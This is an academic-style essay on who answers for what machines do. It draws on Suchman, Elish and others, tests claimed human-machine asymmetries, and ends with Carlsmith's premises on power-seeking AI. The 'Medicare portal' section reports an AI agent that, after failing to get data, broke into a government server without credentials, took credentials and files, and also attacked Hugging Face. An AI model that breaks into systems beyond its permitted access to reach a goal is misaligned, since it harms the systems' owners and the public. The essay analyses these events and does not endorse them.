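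Suchman moves from one sense to the other in *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, an essay on how companies design technology. In the version she presented at the Santa Fe Institute (2000), she extends Haraway's hope that people might become "answerable for what we learn how to see" to what they learn how to build. She reasons that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and that a designer who states hers makes her work intelligible to others, including what it leaves out. Suchman then says that having such a partial view is what makes a person responsible for it.

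This does not follow without further premises. The ladies at Boyle's air-pump also saw the experiment from a particular position, and that did not make them responsible for the suffocating birds. A security camera also has a view from a particular position, but it is not responsible for what it records. A designer is answerable because she acts on her partial view when she could have looked further, and because other people have to live with the result. Suchman could add these premises without abandoning any of her claims, and the rest of the essay suggests that she accepts them.

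The two senses are better understood as connected in practice. People can answer properly for an event only if somebody can work out what happened and who did what. An arrangement that makes events hard to follow therefore protects the people in it from having to answer, even if nobody designed it to.

### How "autonomous" hides an author

This practical connection explains why Suchman objects, in the 1998 essay and the 2007 book, to calling technology autonomous. Her argument is roughly that people decide what a machine will do, whom it will serve and what it may ignore. Once others describe the machine as acting by itself, the effects of those decisions look like facts about the machine, or about where technology is heading. Nobody then asks the people who made the decisions to defend them, so they keep their power and make the next decisions on the same terms.

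In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) makes what looks like the opposite complaint, attacking the myth of a lone creator who hands new technology to passive recipients. This myth makes designers too visible. The two complaints are compatible if makers draw attention to themselves when there is credit to take, and to the machine when something has gone wrong. A clear example would be a company that said "we" when describing a model's successes and "the model" when describing its break-ins.

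The last step of the argument, the causal claim that a way of talking keeps people in power, is the least secure. Designers might keep their position for other reasons, such as money, patents and a shortage of other people who can do the work. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to find cases in which people described a machine as the actor and check whether its makers escaped questions they would otherwise have faced.

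### Where designers stand

Suchman's 2002 essay compares three positions that designers can take. Much of her evidence comes from her twenty years at Xerox.

In the *view from nowhere*, designers treat their training as a licence to define other people's problems and deliver solutions to users they know nothing about. This suits a manufacturer that wants to ship the same product everywhere. Because the designers never state their own position, nobody can tell who is responsible for the product. Suchman writes that she kept returning to the question "Who is doing what to whom here?" in discussions of design.

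Suchman calls her next position *detached intimacy*, drawing on work by Ina Wagner. Scientific and technical communities pick out the parts of reality that suit their existing ways of thinking. Their members assume that they all see things the same way, and they work in laboratories or at computer screens, far from the practical consequences. These designers answer to their employer, and they can be deeply committed to their company and colleagues, but they rarely meet anyone who might seriously challenge them.

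Under Suchman's alternative, *located accountability*, designers would identify their own part in how a system is made and used, take responsibility for that part, and treat their knowledge as incomplete without that of people elsewhere. They would also recognise that the people who install, adapt and maintain the system do design work. Suchman calls designers' control over technology illusory, and wants them to give it up and ask at each turn how to proceed responsibly.

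Responsibility on this account does not depend on control, so designers cannot escape it by pointing out that they could not control everything. This is an advantage over the 1998 essay's emphasis on who conceived a project. But located accountability is advice to conscientious designers, and is of little use to a person the system has harmed. It leaves open what anyone owes her, and who decides when each designer thinks the fault lies in someone else's part. Suchman describes knowledge as something "for which we are all responsible", but shared responsibility does not tell the injured person whom to turn to.

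Barad's account has a similar difficulty. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), she holds that people are responsible for the cuts they help to make because they are part of the process that produces them. This basis is too broad, because the ventilator is part of the process too. To reach Suchman's conclusion, we must add that only some participants can hear a complaint, give reasons and change what they do next. Goodwin met that condition when she explained why she had drawn the boundary of her study round the patient and the machine. A reader who thinks she should have included the ODP can object to her directly.

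### Weapons and crumple zones

The question of who answers for a machine is most serious when the machine kills people. The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. *Human–Machine Autonomies*, a 2016 chapter on such weapons by Suchman and the technology scholar Jutta Weber, treats autonomy as an effect of how people talk about machines and arrange them, and rejects the premise that it is "an intrinsic capacity of an entity".

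On this view, a weapon that selects its own target is still carrying out decisions people made earlier about what counts as a target, which sensor readings stand for one, and where and for how long the weapon can search. Those people had a part in the attack even if the operator was absent when it happened.

Suchman has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, but if autonomy is not a property that a weapon can have, it is hard to see what a ban would prohibit. The best answer is that it would prohibit any arrangement in which no person can examine a particular attack and stop it. An inspector could check for that without settling what autonomy is. But this answer concedes that the lack of human direction at the time of the attack matters a great deal.

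A search for the people behind a machine can also find the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish makes this point in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators, although, like the users of the copier, they had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a display that lacked the information they needed. Elish also discusses the crash of Air France flight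 447 in 2009, whose pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

A few selected accidents can show that blame sometimes falls this way, but not how often. They also correct Suchman's argument about hidden authors. In Elish's cases, one person is in plain view, and attention to that person keeps the designers and managers out of sight. Investigators who look for the person behind the machine and stop at the first one they find will make this worse.

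### Agency as a licence

In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Timaite and Castelle apply these concerns to the companies that sell AI agents. They argue that agency is a status people confer on others, and they compare it to a licence, following the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues.

Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from linguistic anthropology, which divides it into flexibility and accountability. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, put it together to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties concerning it and may have to give reasons for it. Timaite and Castelle examine six definitions of an agent that researchers in AI and neighbouring fields proposed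 between 1993 and 1997. All six include control over behaviour, but only one includes any element of accountability. Its author, Cristiano Castelfranchi, worked on systems in which several programs interact.

Timaite and Castelle conclude that when companies call models agents, they use a word that normally implies accountability but leave the accountability out. If the system then does harm, its makers can conveniently blame it. Timaite and Castelle warn that giving AI systems legal personhood would invite "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do. They ask users whether they would blame an agent for a failure, or accept its explanation, given that a model's account of its own earlier output may have little to do with how it produced that output. They also ask whether anyone would give an agent a present and expect one back.

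Timaite and Castelle say that agency is meaningless without reference to social accountability, but their own example of a licence shows that this is too strong. California granted permission for driverless cars and later revoked it. That changed where the cars were allowed to go, but they could presumably drive just as well the day after.

Their point about blame is more plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They show that companies would have an incentive to shift blame onto their models, but they study definitions, which cannot show whether the public accepts the shift. A footnote in the paper cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which people who learned that a robot had caused harm tended to look for a human to hold accountable.

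### The Medicare portal

Events in Australia in 2026 allow a better test. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

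An agent running on this model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a government agency, Services Australia, which has a portal of statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. OpenAI says that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

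Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, having gone back over earlier training and evaluation runs |
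| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has the flaw |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
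| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

Almost twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email, and OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least the last four. OpenAI had started looking through old runs only because its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

At the October hearing, Kwon apologised and said that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it is better to pass on partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers,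 he said people had thought of it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The government announced its plans on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Ministers expect to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. The police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

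### Who acted, and who answered?

Nearly everyone described the agent as the one that acted. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and his deputy, Richard Marles, as saying that it chose to "scale the fence". OpenAI's email of 10 September announced a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. The email read as if a helpful outsider had noticed the flaw, though OpenAI's own agent had exploited it.

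But nobody asked the agent to answer for anything. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman declined to appear at the hearing, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes, so Kwon flew in to apologise. Politicians named OpenAI from the first press conference on, and the company said "our models" throughout. People apparently had no difficulty treating the machine as the actor and its maker as the party that had to answer for what it did.

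The Australian case counts against the simplest version of the argument about hidden authors. According to The National (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had complained after the Hugging Face attack that the press was talking about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. In Australia, talk of a wilful agent did not stop anybody from holding the company to account. OpenAI stayed out of view until September because it had not told anyone, and a different vocabulary would not have changed that.

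Elish's pattern did not appear either. OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs for trouble, so probably no operator was close enough to this run to take the blame.

A more careful version of Suchman's argument holds up better. OpenAI answered as a company, and the public heard very little about the decisions inside it. Somebody decided to run a model without the usual safeguards where it could reach live government websites, and somebody decided that an email to a public inbox was enough. Kwon's remark about "a technical situation" fairly describes detached intimacy. The staff saw this as a problem in a training run, and the natural people to tell were other technical staff. They seem to have realized late that a foreign government might see it differently.

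OpenAI also supplied most of the account of the incident it was answering for. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, so it had to start from what the company told it. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement at the end of that month said the model had retrieved some. The two senses of accountability are connected here because Australia could hold the company answerable only for what somebody had made intelligible, and at first only the company could do that.

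One detail does not fit Suchman's account, because it shows a maker renewing its power without hiding its authorship. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says it will "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It also promises an Australian task force with independent experts. The company's involvement may well be useful, since few people know more about the problem. But it gives OpenAI a hand in shaping the rules that will govern it, a role it acquired by admitting authorship.

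### Many hands

Some will object that talk of authors misdescribes how such systems come about, and that insisting on a human author here means blaming someone without having found who was responsible. The agent's behaviour depended on thousands of people, most of whom never met, and on an ageing portal with a security flaw. As far as anyone has shown, none of those people chose or foresaw the break-in. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" when she wrote about accountability for computers in 1996.

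This is right as an objection to the word "author", since nobody at OpenAI wrote the commands that opened the files. An actor-network theorist might well understand the event better than an investigator with a suspect in mind. She would notice the old portal and the slow inbox, both of which the Australian government had reason to fix. But they would not explain why OpenAI, rather than the portal, owed Australia an apology.

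The objection wrongly assumes that only the author of an act can answer for it. Whoever chose the model's safeguards and its internet access did not choose the break-in, but can still explain those choices and defend or regret them. Responsibility for the four weeks of silence is even simpler to assign, because by then the agent had finished, the security team had recorded the incident, and the only decision left was whom to tell.

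"Nobody foresaw it" also becomes a weaker excuse over time. It may have some force for June, but it has much less for anything after August, when OpenAI had a record of what its agents had done. The company seems to accept this. Kwon told the inquiry that it now monitors training runs in real time, and that the week before the hearing it took no more than 48 hours to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion.

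One of the review's suggestions is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that any employee intended or predicted the act. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal is still only an option for the government to consider, but it would give somebody the authority to decide who must answer, which located accountability does not do.

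It would still leave a gap. If nobody yet knows how to prevent this kind of behaviour reliably, a company might take every reasonable step and its agents might still do harm, with no person at fault. A legislature could make companies pay regardless, as owners sometimes must when their dogs hurt someone, but that would compensate the victim without giving her an explanation.

Getting an explanation may be expensive. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over 500,000 US dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, and was using its own AI models to help read them.

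## Which human capacities are machines said to lack, and do AI systems of 2026 lack them?

Suchman tries to explain how people differ from machines without saying that people have an ability machines lack. Other critics of generalised symmetry named particular human capacities, such as belonging to a culture or aiming at a future, and said that machines lack them. Such a claim is easier to test than one about history, because engineers can build a machine and see whether it has the capacity. But the critics mostly had microbes, televisions or simple programs in mind, and they seldom said what a machine would have to do to prove them wrong.

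### Growing up in a culture

Collins and Yearley attacked Callon and Latour in 1992 with a dilemma that Pickering summarises in *The Mangle of Practice* (1993). A sociologist who wants to write about what microbes do in a laboratory has two options. She can study scientists' accounts of the microbes, but then she is studying people. Or she can describe the microbes themselves, but the scientists have the instruments and training for that, so she has to rely on what they tell her. Collins and Yearley concluded that sociologists should study people and not the agency of things.

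Callon and Latour replied in the same year that these are not the only options. Pickering, who admits he is not confident that he has understood them, thinks they are appealing to semiotics. In a text, an actant can begin as something the scientists made up, become a real entity, and then change back. The analyst can follow these changes without deciding which description is right. Pickering calls this ingenious but also a kind of retreat, because actor-network theory was supposed to be about instruments that do things in the world, and its defenders were now talking about texts. He adds in a footnote that even if things help to write texts, only people read them.

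His own answer to the dilemma is better. Even the scientists building a new machine don't know in advance what it will do, so a sociologist who follows their work as it happens is in no worse a position than they are. This argument holds for research in progress, but not for a finished television, which an engineer understands much better than a sociologist does. Language models are closer to research in progress, since their developers find out what a new model can do largely by testing it.

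The dilemma is about how sociologists should work, not what machines lack. In a separate argument, which Lilley reports in *The “Human-Machine” Schism in STS*, Collins says that machines only behave, whereas people act with intentions. Some human acts are standardised, such as shutting a door after everyone who passes. Others, such as a good porter leaving the door open for a visitor who has gone back to the van for another box, need a feel for the situation, which people get from immersion in a culture. Collins thinks machines will remain different from people as long as nobody has socialised them. Actor-network theorists answer that the qualities of people and machines vary with the relations they are in, and that machines may look subservient only because people have framed them that way.

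The words "as long as" make Collins's claim testable. No machine of 1992 could have been used to test it, but language models can, because they learn from an enormous amount of what members of a culture have written to each other. They can write a tactful letter declining a wedding invitation, and change its tone if the bride is an old friend, so it is false that machines would never manage socially nuanced acts. If socialisation means whatever enables someone to do such things, the models have had a good deal of it.

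Collins's supporters can reply that exposure to a culture differs from being brought up in it. Adults correct a child, she cares what they think of her, and in time she changes the culture herself. Developers do correct language models, by having people rate their answers and adjusting the model to match. But the raters don't know the people who will use the system, and they do most of their work before anyone uses it. A new employee, by contrast, spends her first month learning, mostly without being told, which jokes her colleagues will tolerate and who expects a copy of which email.

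This suggests a fairer test than the letter. Researchers could put a system into a group with unwritten rules for several months and see whether it learns the rules from people's reactions and notices when the rules change. A system that did this as well as a new employee would refute the more defensible form of the claim.

Existing experiments cover parts of the test. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) mentions a study by Ashery and colleagues in which interacting language models settled on shared conventions. So models can develop conventions without anyone dictating them, but these models interacted only with each other, and joining a group of people may be harder.

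The other experiment, which Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, shows that a newcomer's success depends on more than its ability. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played against a person and some against a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners knew they were bots.

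Actor-network theorists can fairly claim that this result supports them, since the bot's ability to win cooperation depended on what its partner believed about it. The result is also awkward for Collins, because a machine may never become socialised, however quickly it learns, if people will not treat it as one of them. People would then be helping to maintain the remaining difference between themselves and machines.

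### Aiming at a future

Pickering agreed with Callon and Latour that things act. But he thought their symmetry between people and things broke down over intention, because people "construct goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states" and then try to bring those states about. He saw no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do the same.

His main example is the physicist Donald Glaser. In the early 1950s, physicists were struggling to collect data on the so-called strange particles, which rarely turned up in cloud chambers, tanks of vapour in which a passing particle leaves a trail of droplets. Glaser reasoned that a denser substance would give the particles more to hit. He tried a series of liquids and solids without seeing any tracks, but by 1952 he had a small working prototype of the bubble chamber, in which particles leave trails of bubbles in a superheated liquid.

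Glaser wanted to use the chamber to study cosmic rays, which arrive unpredictably, so he needed a second detector to set it off whenever a particle came through. Several arrangements failed, including one triggered by the faint "plink" of the liquid starting to boil. He worked out that the tracks vanished before the chamber could expand, and moved to accelerators, which deliver particles on schedule. He had hoped to avoid accelerators because using them meant joining what he called an army of people. He had invented the chamber partly to save cosmic-ray physics and its quieter way of working.

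Pickering calls each obstacle a *resistance* and each response an *accommodation*. The alternation between them is the "mangle" of his title, named after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. Glaser's goals changed in this process, as did his equipment. This is close to Suchman's view that people work out what to do as they go, and it keeps much of the symmetry between human and machine. Neither Glaser nor the chamber had a course fixed in advance, though Glaser, unlike the chamber, was pursuing a goal.

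A machine would refute Pickering's claim if it organised its actions around a state of affairs that did not yet exist. The chess programs of 1993 already met this condition, read literally, because they compared possible future positions and chose moves that led to the good ones. Pickering could object that winning was the programmer's goal, but he would then be distinguishing humans from machines by whose goals they pursue rather than by whether they aim at a future.

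AI agents fit his description even better. The agent in the Medicare case had a question to answer, failed to get data from one government body and tried another. This is resistance and accommodation in his sense. An agent can also stop to write and test a program, a step that brings it closer to an answer only through what it will do afterwards. This distinguishes it from water, which finds its way round a rock but won't climb out of a hollow to reach the sea.

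METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how far this ability extends. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

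METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Neither problem casts much doubt on the growth from minutes to many hours.

The hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the system may take far less. So the figure is closer to a measure of difficulty than of how long a system can keep pursuing a goal. A 50 per cent success rate would also be worryingly low for a human colleague. Most importantly for Pickering's claim, METR chooses the goal and decides what counts as reaching it.

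Glaser gave up one goal and chose another because he understood what the first had been for, and such a test cannot detect that ability. Researchers could look for it by giving an agent a project whose aim becomes pointless halfway through, then checking whether the agent notices and proposes something that would still serve the person who asked. An agent with a long time horizon might well finish the original project and hand over something useless.

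Pickering's reason for separating people from televisions therefore does not separate people from AI agents. He could add that real intentions require consciousness, but that would be a different claim, since his definition does not mention consciousness. He could also say that people choose among their goals in light of other things they want. Glaser's story supports this claim, which sets a more demanding standard than Pickering's article does.

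### Noticing a misunderstanding

Suchman's copier could not repair misunderstandings because it detected so little of what its users said and did. A language model in a written conversation receives every word the user types. Researchers can therefore study the other two limits on her list, whether a machine can work out what people mean and whether it can construct a suitable reply.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when users reveal what they want a little at a time. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and broke each one into pieces. In one, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the broken-up version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one by one. A model given only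 the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60 may answer three hours. When the user adds that snowballs melt, the model has to revise its answer to five.

Another language model played the user and decided which piece of the instruction to reveal next. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The tasks included writing programs, querying databases and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by 39 per cent on average. Performance dropped even when the conversation had only two turns.

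They tried several ways of presenting the same information to two OpenAI models. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
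| One piece at a time, with all the pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second row shows that breaking up the instruction did little harm by itself. The last two rows are more surprising, because the model's answers improved when the user only repeated what it had already been told. Unlike the copier, which lacked information about its users, these models had the information but used it badly. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on that answer even after it turned out to be wrong. Two models that reason at length before replying did no better. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

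The models still seem able to do the tasks in conversation. Laban and Hayashi measured separately how well a model did in its best runs and how much its runs varied. When the instruction came in pieces, the best runs were only 16 per cent worse, but the variation more than doubled. On the same instruction, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points. A person who only sometimes recovers from a misunderstanding has the ability but is unreliable, and the same seems true of the models.

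The simulated user also made recovery harder because it never told the model that an answer was wrong, whereas an ordinary user who read "three hours" might well object. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes this criticism, calling such users "lazy". It attributes the problem to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, not to a lack of reasoning power. Performance recovered substantially across several models when a system rewrote the user's words before they reached the model.

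This is useful for improving chatbots, but the rewriting step works out what the user meant, which is a large part of repair. In Suchman's terms, the capacity belongs to the configuration of rewriter and model, which together can do something the model alone often does not do.

Laban and Hayashi did not give people the same test, and a human assistant who got instructions in pieces by email might also answer too soon. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) does compare records of real chatbot conversations with a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

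| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that correct or rephrase something the assistant got wrong | 23% | 7% |
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' follow-up requests for each one by the assistant | about 16 | about 2 |
| Assistants' turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's abstract says that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison were the chatbots' users, who have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant clarified exactly as rarely as the chatbots did, so the result does not show that machines lack a human habit of clarifying.

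The other rows show a clearer difference. Chatbots hardly ever asked for more information, often gave far too much, and left users to correct misunderstandings. Some of this difference is due to the tasks, because the human assistants handled requests such as booking a hotel, which leave less room for misunderstanding than a request for a short story. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the collections are hard to compare directly.

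They also found that trouble tends to continue. In 12 per cent of one set of chatbot conversations, the user began by trying to fix a misunderstanding, usually one left over from an earlier session. After a user made such an attempt, there was a 30 per cent chance that their next turn would be another. This resembles the loops in the copier study, but the repetition could also come from hard requests, which would cause trouble at every turn.

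To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues collected about 1,700 opening requests from real users. Some were clear, and others seemed to need a question in return, such as code with no instructions. The models got only 23 per cent right on average, about the same as a model that never asked anything would have scored. They did almost perfectly on the clear requests but took the right initiative on only about 2 per cent of the rest.

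The low score partly reflects how the researchers decided which answers counted as right. They trained a program to predict, from a request alone, whether the user would later run into trouble. The program did only modestly better than chance, though the researchers kept the cases where it was both confident and correct. One of the requests that supposedly called for clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be happy with a list of common causes.

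When a similar program told the small model Llama 3.1 8B when to ask a question, the model's score rose to 54 per cent. This result overstates how well the method works, because much the same kind of program had picked the test questions. But it shows that even a small model can ask for clarification when prompted. The model rarely does so by default, probably because its developers trained it to follow instructions, and users tend to reward an answer more than a question.

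Weizenbaum said that a conversation program would have to start revealing its misunderstandings. The models in these two studies often gave long, confident replies that hid theirs. But these models all date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. The results identify a fault to look for in the systems of late 2026, but give no reason to think it is permanent.

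The claim that machines lack the capacity to repair misunderstandings would be refuted if a system did this as well as human assistants on the same requests, with users free to object. Suchman's original difficulty would still arise outside written conversation, because a model that receives only typed text has no more information than the copier did about which page is on the glass.

### Deciding what to work on

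Testing Suchman's claim that persons initiate technological projects requires a standard that a machine could in principle meet. A reasonable standard is that the machine chooses an aim nobody assigned it and obtains the time, money or help to pursue it.

Companies that build AI systems also use them in their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that the intern works under human direction and that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

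In the same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a strong word for work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic says that it used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and they have reason to tell investors that research is speeding up and governments that people are still in charge. The two figures also measure different things, so they cannot be used to tell which company has handed over more.

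Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) provides a small independent check. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers, so here too people had chosen the questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, though they do suggest that in the summer of 2026 it was easier to hand over the labour of research than the judgement about what makes a result worth having.

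The research evidence supports Suchman's claim for now. The harder cases are those in which an agent does something nobody asked for while working on an assigned task. Fenoglio says that OpenAI's agents adopted no goal of their own when they attacked Hugging Face, because they were pursuing an objective that people had set, though by means nobody had specified.

This argument would also imply that most employees never initiate anything, because they pursue someone else's objectives. Suppose a laboratory head tells a junior physicist to find a better detector, and she invents the bubble chamber. Most people would say that the bubble chamber was her project, although the broader aim was her employer's. If someone can initiate a project while pursuing another's objective, the break-ins look like small projects that agents started.

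Suchman could distinguish the cases by what a person can do after starting something. The physicist can ask for a budget, put her name on the chamber and argue for building a bigger one. An agent whose run ends when the task does can do none of this. But laboratories decide whether to allow these things, so the difference would disappear if a company gave a system its own allowance of computing time and let it decide what to study. OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it lets such a system set its own priorities, Suchman's premise will no longer hold.

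### Taking on a commitment

When Dr Butler tells a surgeon that the patient is ready, the surgeon can ask how he knows, and will trust him less next time if he is wrong. The philosopher Robert Brandom says that such a speaker has undertaken a *commitment* and needs an *entitlement* to it, which he might gain by checking the monitor. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

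Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that language models produce sentences that enter this practice without taking part in it. He gives three conditions: only the people who receive an output decide whether it is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. He holds that these conditions apply however capable a system becomes, though greater capability makes them easier to forget. He thinks a flight controller does not take on commitments, even if it runs complicated operations extremely reliably.

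The Medicare case fits his second condition, since nobody asked the agent to answer for the break-in. The first condition is less secure, because in some cases machines did much of the assessing. In both 2025 studies of repair, a language model sorted the other models' replies into types. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led a piece of work.

Fenoglio could correctly reply that people chose the judges and decided to accept their verdicts. Laban and Hayashi, for instance, checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5 per cent. But on this reading, the condition requires only that a person is involved at some later stage. Fenoglio says something similar about agents that exchange messages with no human present, where he thinks the human interpretation has only been postponed. If a person can always come in later, it is very hard to describe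 a case that would violate the condition.

Researchers have found that language models can sometimes predict their own behaviour and can give limited, unreliable reports of their internal states. Fenoglio accepts these findings but says openly that no behaviour, however impressive, could show that a system has undertaken a commitment. In his view, that depends on the system's position among others who can challenge and sanction it.

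This is a reasonable view, not just an evasion. A forged banknote could be physically identical to a real one and still not be money, because no central bank issued it, and examining the paper more closely would not reveal that. It follows that tests like METR's could never refute Fenoglio, and that they never supported him either.

Fenoglio leaves open whether changes in institutions could give an AI system the position he describes. A hypothetical agent that sells advice might have to lodge a deposit out of its own earnings, and clients could demand reasons for its advice. If the advice was careless, a court would take money from the deposit rather than from the company that built the agent, and after three such judgments the agent would lose its licence. Under these rules, others could challenge the agent, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements.

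If Fenoglio accepted that this agent takes on commitments, an observation could count against his asymmetry after all, though it would be a legal observation rather than a technical one. He describes the human side's monopoly "not as a contingent feature of current technology", but it would then be a contingent feature of current law. Suchman could easily accept this, since she already thinks the difference between people and machines is historical.

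He might instead refuse, on the ground that the agent would not care about losing its deposit. He does say that a language model has no stake in a conversation. That may well be right, but a system has a stake or lacks one whatever position others give it. His criterion would then depend on a capacity, and he would need to explain how to tell whether a system had it.

Companies are the nearest precedent for holding AI agents to their commitments. A company can make promises, and a court can fine it for breaking them, although the company itself feels nothing. The fine has an effect because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. Anyone who wants to penalize AI agents in the same way has to say who would mind if an agent lost its deposit, or show that the penalty can work even if nobody minds.

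## Do the asymmetry arguments weaken the case for autonomous AI risk?

An AI agent that could not take on a commitment, and had no stake in what it wrote, might still do a great deal of damage. The capacities that machines lack therefore matter to the case for autonomous AI risk only if that case relies on them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) presents a version of the case that states each premise separately, so we can check whether any premise relies on those capacities. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks.

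### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument covers the years up to 2070, and each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but that still look attractive to use.
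4. Some of the systems in use will meet circumstances in which they do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith does not think this is likely. In 2021 he put the chance at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

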